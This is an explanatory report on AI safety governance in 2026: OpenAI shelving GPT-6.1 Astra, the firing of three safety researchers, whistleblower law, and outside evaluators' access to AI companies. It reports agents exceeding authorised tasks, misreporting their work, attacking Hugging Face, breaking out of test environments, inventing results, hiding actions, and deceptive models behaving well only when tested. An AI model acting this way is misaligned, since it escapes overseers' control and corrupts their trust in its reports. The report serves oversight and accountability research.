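OpenAI then went much further than the rule required. It stopped other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models when they had access to tools, until it had added more safeguards. This time the first warning came from its own monitoring, although the company had been under scrutiny for the previous two months because of the July attack.

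### The release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of a safety review. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

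The new model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a hard task, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told the Journal the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The paper called the decision to scrap the launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, when a company would normally want something new to sell.

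Jain's account is better evidence than an anonymous report, though Jain works for OpenAI and the company benefits from looking careful. The decision followed internal tests of this model, and no outsider had complained about it. But the lawsuits, investigations and incidents of the summer had made another failure much more damaging for OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether the company would have done the same in June.

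Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI a moderate amount. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news. Customers missed an upgrade but could still buy these new models. OpenAI also kept working on the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so it may recover much of its investment through a later version.

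OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a company that pays for an AI agent to write its software doesn't want the agent to misreport what it has done.

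## What happens to employees who press a safety objection?

Many safety objections begin with one employee raising an unwelcome concern with a manager. At an AI company, that employee usually owns shares, and the manager may be able to dismiss her. Nobody publishes figures on how often employees suffer for objecting. The evidence comes from interviews and from disputes between employers and employees over why the employee left.

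### What ethics staff told interviewers

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. They found them largely through professional contacts and referrals. Interviewees commonly complained that nobody was clearly accountable for harm, and that managers acted only when journalists or customers put pressure on the company. They also said that employers judged their work by measures better suited to product teams.

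Two years later, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on 25 interviews with people responsible for bringing ethics into AI products, also recruited largely through contacts and referrals. The interviewees had little authority. They had to persuade product teams, whose main concern was the next launch, and had few numbers to support their case. For example, if an ethics specialist asks for two more weeks to fix a photo tool that lightens dark skin, the product manager's appraisal would show the late launch but not the customer complaints that the fix prevented.

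When a company reorganises often, a specialist might spend a year winning an engineering manager's trust, then have to start again with his replacement. Without a settled procedure, an objection becomes a personal request, and the person who makes it can get a reputation for being difficult. Ali and colleagues concluded that people took a great personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

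In *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. They found that even well-paid engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and some held back because their position was precarious, for example because they needed the income or a work visa.

Samples like these can help show how objections stall, but not how often they fail or how often companies punish the people who make them. People with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview than people whose managers quietly fixed the problem. The researchers also didn't hear the managers' side of the same disputes. All three studies came out before most of the safety disputes at the leading AI companies.

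### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from training text. Google already used such models in its search engine. In November, Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

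Gebru asked who had objected to the paper and why. She wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about how Google treated her and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they changed nothing. On 2 December she announced that Google had ended her employment immediately.

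Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, and that her email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, when they needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

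Whether Gebru resigned matters in employment law, but it matters less for judging how Google handled the objection. She had offered to negotiate a departure, and Google chose to make it immediate. If Le Roux's experience was typical, Google's reviewers held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard. But Google also had a separate complaint about her email, and no court has decided whether the paper or the email mattered more in its decision.

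More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of its Ethical AI team, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said that Mitchell had moved confidential files outside the company. The paper still came out a few weeks later, but the team had lost both its leaders.

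### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence.

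Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. OpenAI withdrew the terms within days and released most former employees from their promise.

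Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the clause may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because an employee who believes that criticism could cost her $2 million will probably stay silent, and then the company never needs to take her shares. OpenAI gave up the clause only after a journalist found out about it, more than a month after Kokotajlo had left.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements. They also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The letter, whose text is in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, also asked for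 an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A group of senators then asked whom the company's whistleblower channels report to, in Senator Schatz's office's *Letter to OpenAI*. This matters because even an anonymous hotline can deliver a warning to the executive it concerns.

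### What an objection can cost

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years, and an employee who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. For example, a safety researcher with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would keep $1 million in shares and lose the other $1 million if she left after two years.

Suppose an employee has a $2 million share grant, half of it vested, and wants a release delayed. She thinks pressing the objection would raise her risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of $100,000 in unvested shares. She also thinks she has a one-in-four chance of winning the argument, and that a delay would lower the value of the whole grant by 3%, or $60,000. That adds an expected loss of $15,000, for a total of about $115,000. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, if she also meant to speak publicly after a dismissal,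 she would have put her vested $1 million at risk too, raising the total to about $215,000.

With these invented figures, the fear of losing her job matters much more than the effect on the share price. Ending the exit clause removes almost half the cost. A rival that hired her might replace her lost shares, which would reduce the cost further. But there are few such employers, and one that heard she had left over a leak might hesitate to hire her.

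Employees of a private company also depend on it to turn their shares into money, because they can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. A sale of employees' shares was pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Transformer reports that 95% of staff signed the letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. The staff had a financial reason to want the dispute to end quickly, though nobody can tell how much money, rather than loyalty, motivated them to sign.

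### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, that Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that examined the attack, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

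Much of what led up to the dismissals appears undisputed. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can read that text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI used such records to investigate the July attack. A later Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, says some AI workers were discussing new model designs that would write out fewer reasoning steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

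Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it once he had removed company secrets. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak.

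Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a statement from the company's research leaders, who described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had discussed publicly. They added that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It has not said publicly what information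 they mishandled. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation and that they never shared its confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, even though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

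Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she later asked the company to remove that access, but it didn't. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The public therefore has no clear account of what Wang did wrong.

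### Could both accounts be true?

OpenAI may have found real violations and still punished them more severely because it considered these employees troublesome. To find out, an outsider would need to know what happened to other employees who used Signal for work or opened the wrong email. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping personnel files private, but outsiders then can't check its explanation.

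The timing fits either account, since the dismissals came about a month after both METR's report on the attack and the leak about Astra. Earlier disputes at OpenAI don't show which account is right either. In April 2024 the company reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, a claim the blogger Zvi finds credible. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

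In each of these cases the company cited an offence unrelated to the objection, as Google did when it dismissed Mitchell. This pattern is a reason for suspicion. But safety researchers handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so honest leak investigations would also often involve them.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, the three said that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in this claim, and nobody has surveyed the remaining employees, but it is plausible because OpenAI has not explained what the three did. If OpenAI had said that Korbak sent METR a particular file, his colleagues would know not to send that file. Since they don't know what he did, the safest course for them is to tell METR less about everything.

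The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, although one, Apollo Research, faces limits on publishing what employees tell it, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Whether OpenAI adopts such rules would be a useful test of that agreement.

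### Why companies guard their designs

OpenAI had a strong reason to look for the source of the leak. A model's internal design can decide which company leads the market, and a rival that learns of a successful technique may copy it within months. There was also a safety reason, because leaked news that a less readable design works well could help start a race towards models that people cannot monitor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report confused, but also worried about starting such a race.

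Anthropic, which had a better relationship with METR that autumn, also restricts what employees may share. It agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, but told employees not to share model architectures because they might leak. A company could not work if each employee decided which of its secrets the public should know.

The October case was difficult because the secret and the safety concern were closely connected. An evaluator who learns that a new model writes out half as many reasoning steps as the last one knows that it will be harder to monitor, but a competitor can also learn something about the design from the same fact. Balesni could remove names and technical details from his proposal but still had to state its subject.

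Since 2016, people have been able to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under American trade secret law, but only to report a suspected violation of law. This exception doesn't cover disclosures to an evaluator like METR. An employee therefore needs the company's permission to share trade secrets with an evaluator, and one who isn't sure whether she has it will probably keep quiet.

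### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law that specifically protects staff who report dangers from the most advanced AI models. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends a general whistleblower law of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. A federal whistleblower bill for AI staff is before the US Congress but has not become law.

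| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the largest models | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
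| Through which channel | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate | The employer's own channel or a public authority; the press in limited cases | The federal government, including Congress, and superiors |
| Status | In force | In force | Pending in November 2026 |

### How SB 53 would apply to the three researchers

California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update their directors every quarter on the reports it receives. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the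 safeguards.

Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, since they investigated a serious incident. Wang might, depending on her duties as a programme manager. They raised their concerns with executives, which is a channel the act protects. It is less clear whether the act protects what they said. A warning that the industry may lose the ability to read its models' reasoning is about a direction of research, and a court might not see it as describing a specific and substantial danger. A complaint that METR was getting too little access seems even less likely to qualify.

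Their statements to METR and Greenblatt have the weakest protection, because the act's list of recipients includes the attorney general but not outside evaluators. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that in September he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An employee who took her concerns about the attack to his office that month would have been much safer legally than one who sent them to a researcher on Signal.

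If a court found that even one of their internal warnings qualified, the rules of evidence would favour the three. They would have to show only that the warning probably contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would mean telling the court which policies they broke and how. A separate California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a superior or a public body, but the three would need to identify the breach.

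### The European rules and the stalled federal bill

EU law protects more people and puts more of the burden of proof on the employer. A company that dismisses someone after a protected report has to prove that it had other grounds. The AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, has an anonymous reporting tool. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, have promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks.

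An OpenAI employee in Dublin could rely on much of this. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but would probably struggle to get a European court to protect her job. The directive also has the same gap as SB 53 for disclosures to evaluators, since a conversation with METR is not a report to an authority or, in most cases, a report through the employer's own channel.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would have fitted the October case best. It has sponsors from both parties, led by Republican senator Chuck Grassley. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public, so an employee would not always need to show that her employer had broken a law. She would have six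 years to bring a claim. Unlike the securities fraud programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting. It would not obviously protect what an employee tells an outside evaluator.

Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government. In late September 2026, days before OpenAI's dismissals became public, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider talks between the parties on AI safety had also stalled. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

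The Democrats won control of both houses of the next Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a broader AI bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. Such duties could help whistleblowers even if the bill doesn't mention whistleblowers. An employee who objects today that an auditor is seeing too little is disagreeing with her employer about policy, but if the law required the audit, she might be reporting a breach of it.

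## How independent are outside evaluators working inside an AI company?

An outside evaluator has no promotion or unvested shares to lose at the company it examines. But the company may be paying the evaluator, and it usually decides which files and systems the evaluator sees. The British Post Office controlled both the payment and the access of the accountants it hired in 2012 to look into its Horizon software.

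### How the Post Office ended an outside review

The Horizon software kept the accounts of Post Office branches. In the 15 years after its introduction in 2000, courts convicted 736 subpostmasters, the people who run the branches, of theft and other financial crimes, according to Computer Weekly's *Did government allow Post Office to sack forensic accountants*. In December 2019, the High Court found that errors in the software could make it look as if money was missing.

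The Post Office considered an outside review in 2010 but decided against it. Rod Ismay, who ran its branch accounting, wrote an internal report instead. He later agreed at the public inquiry into the scandal that his task had been to present "one side of the coin". Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health* recounts that the Post Office's IT staff and Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon software, reassured him when he asked whether it was reliable. In his report, he argued against hiring outsiders partly because Ernst & Young and Deloitte, two large accounting firms, would attach "significant caveats" to their conclusions. The Post Office saw these caveats as a drawback, although readers can trust a review more if it admits what the reviewer couldn't check.

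After continued pressure from Members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. Over three years the firm examined about 140 cases and built a database of more than 34,000 documents. It found that the Post Office had not properly investigated the shortfalls, had ruled out software errors from the start and had too little evidence to prosecute people for theft. In 2015 Second Sight began asking for the full prosecution files, and a month later the Post Office terminated the firm's contract.

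The timing doesn't prove that the request caused the termination, and the lawyer who has pressed the point represented subpostmasters. But the Post Office held the files, paid the firm and could end the work with a month's notice. The subpostmasters waited more than four years for a court to establish what was wrong, and 555 of them had to sue.

If Parliament had paid Second Sight, the Post Office could not have cut off the firm's income, but it could still have withheld the files, so different funding alone would not have saved the review. Evaluators of AI systems also depend on the company under review for both income and access to information, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

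### Why testing the finished model is not enough

AI companies say they want outside checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. But TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that, until recently, companies usually called in evaluators only after training, shortly before launch. At that stage an evaluator can measure how a model behaves but has little chance of finding out why.

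John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist shutdown, has argued that evaluators need deeper access, including to training data. Suppose a model obeys an instruction to shut down in 99 tests out of 100. If its developer never trained it on such tests, the result is decent evidence that the model accepts being switched off. But if the developer trained it on thousands of nearly identical cases, it may have learned to shut down only in cases like those and might resist in an unfamiliar setting. Evaluators can't tell from the score which kind of training the model had, so they need to see the training data.

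Models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, argued in May that this "evaluation awareness" weakens the evidence from ordinary tests. A deceptive model could look harmless during a test and behave differently once in use. Apollo concluded that outsiders need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

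A model can also do harm before its release, and a test in the week before launch comes too late to prevent that harm. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of their test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

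Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could examine a company's training data and methods in confidence and publish only the conclusion, which would protect trade secrets. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a visitor could. But it argues that detecting a model that secretly works against its developers takes different skills from building a model, and that a specialist evaluator could use those skills at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice, because an evaluator that has studied only one training run at one cooperative company has little to compare it with.

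### Six days at OpenAI's offices

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research under a contract with METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives an unusually frank account of the conditions they worked under.

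The outside evaluators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had added the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced that behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

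OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said this later break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. So the investigation could be accurate about the attack on Hugging Face and still leave out what may have been the worst part of the incident.

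The researchers could read the agents' logs only at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, each time to address gaps the researchers had pointed out.

The extra days gave the team much more evidence. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received 1,196 transcripts, most of them new, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Cotra said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the outsiders would have relied on a much smaller sample that the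 company had selected.

They also checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of the worst offenders, many of those messages would have had no matching transcript. The team concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check is limited because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and the agents had communicated in a few other places too.

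### Using a suspect's model to read the evidence

Nobody could have read all of the about 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A transcript of 5 million tokens would contain roughly 3.75 million words and take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The team therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, with mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly described the project as a "slop-vestigation". The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

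This made the researchers dependent on OpenAI for more than documents. The company had to switch off filters that at first stopped the model from discussing cyberattacks. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. If it hadn't raised the limit, the researchers would have analysed less, even with the same budget.

The outside evaluators could not run the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had taken it out of use and said its own researchers could not run it either. This ruled out one of the most useful experiments, putting the model in a similar situation to see what it does. METR had asked for this kind of access in its July proposal for investigating serious incidents.

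OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted the agents' reasoning directly more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. In return, they could describe the terms of the work and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the removal being acknowledged in the text. They reported that it had not.

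The report was still the most detailed public account of that week. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth. The company said the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thought AI companies could give outsiders much more access, since outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have secrets to protect.

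### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

The next step was to place outside assessors inside the company before anything went wrong. These embedded assessors work for another organisation but have access to the company's internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to bringing in assessors with the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so too.

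An engineer at an AI company can usually search the code, read colleagues' messages and ask them about recent events. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a somewhat narrower standard that METR suggested in October, under which outsiders would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

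Anthropic agreed to give METR nearly the same access as its own staff, and in early November METR published an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings worried people in the field enough for some to call for new regulation. METR's work at Anthropic casts doubt on TecnoAndroid's claim that OpenAI was apparently the first company to embed assessors.

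OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued the company. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how to test AI systems, and Goodfire develops tools for looking inside models. OpenAI connected the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, though he hoped he was wrong.

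### The terms of the four agreements

OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. The table uses the company's announcement and the assessors' statements, as thezvi and the press quoted them. "Unclear" means these accounts do not settle the point.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
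| Scope | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, still under discussion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
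| Redaction | OpenAI can remove confidential material, but not just because it is unfavourable | Unclear | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Unclear | Yes, within that limit | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to disclose limits | Yes, including the effect of redactions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

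Apollo's terms are the best documented. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can see relevant code and training data, the records of some training runs, and the rewards the model received. It can also question versions of a model saved partway through training, which would let it find out when a problem began, something it could not learn from the finished model.

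OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only the models, periods and questions the two sides have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to withhold something merely because it is unfavourable. That promise has some value, but Apollo would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it. For example, a record of a model deceiving its trainers will often reveal something about how OpenAI trains models, so the company could usually give a legitimate reason for withholding it.

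METR seems to have the most freedom within its subject. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR can decide what to investigate in the chosen training run and how to test the model. But the investigation covers only that run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

Goodfire's role looks different from the other three because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It may well be the most useful of the four roles for making models safer. But an organisation that helps to correct a training run has a stake in the result, so someone else should judge whether the correction worked.

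### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Under its agreement, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for three days during a training run. If the records Apollo has show the gap, it can publish that without OpenAI's help. If the relevant records are outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, and can report the gap if the company confirms it.

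If OpenAI declines to attest to a relevant statement, Apollo might report the refusal and say that it therefore could not confirm that monitoring had been continuous. Readers would learn that something was in dispute, but not whether the monitor was off for three minutes or three days, or whether the engineer had been wrong.

The rule has a sensible purpose. People misremember things, and an assessor who published every casual remark would soon publish something false. A formal attestation also commits OpenAI to a statement that a regulator or court could later hold against it.

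But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only eight employees have permission to talk to Apollo and two of them worked on the run, the company can probably guess who spoke. After the October dismissals, an engineer might prefer not to mention the monitor.

### What the critics think is missing

Several researchers said OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

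Internal messages matter because formal records are usually written for someone else to read. A log might show that a training run stopped at 14:30, while messages from that day could show that an engineer asked to stop it at noon and a manager told her to wait. An assessor with access to the company's Slack could probably find out within a day why OpenAI took so long to stop the 20 September training run, despite its 30-minute rule for alarms.

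None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo could finish all its work and report that the models had behaved well, even if OpenAI staff had repeatedly ignored the 30-minute rule. The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest, because it should include information on how test results affect the decision to release a model. It would begin in 2027 if both sides go ahead.

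The three dismissed researchers argued that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a dispute with the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen the negotiations from inside. He recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised access like an employee's. Balesni said he asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and nobody had a good answer.

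Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams, and that it set very different terms for each organisation. Companies have good reasons to vet people who will see their most valuable secrets, but it would be a problem if OpenAI rejected a researcher because of her earlier criticism. An agreement could address this by requiring OpenAI to give a written reason for any rejection and allowing the assessor to publish it.

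OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they hear informally. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

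Both sides are largely right. Access to code, training data and half-trained models is far more than most outside evaluators have ever had, and Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the METR agreement as extremely narrow, also thought these were reasonable collaborations. But access to "some of the same" resources is less than an employee has, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise. The gap matters most for finding out what people at the company did, and less for studying what the models did, which is what OpenAI asked the assessors to do.

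### Who pays the evaluators

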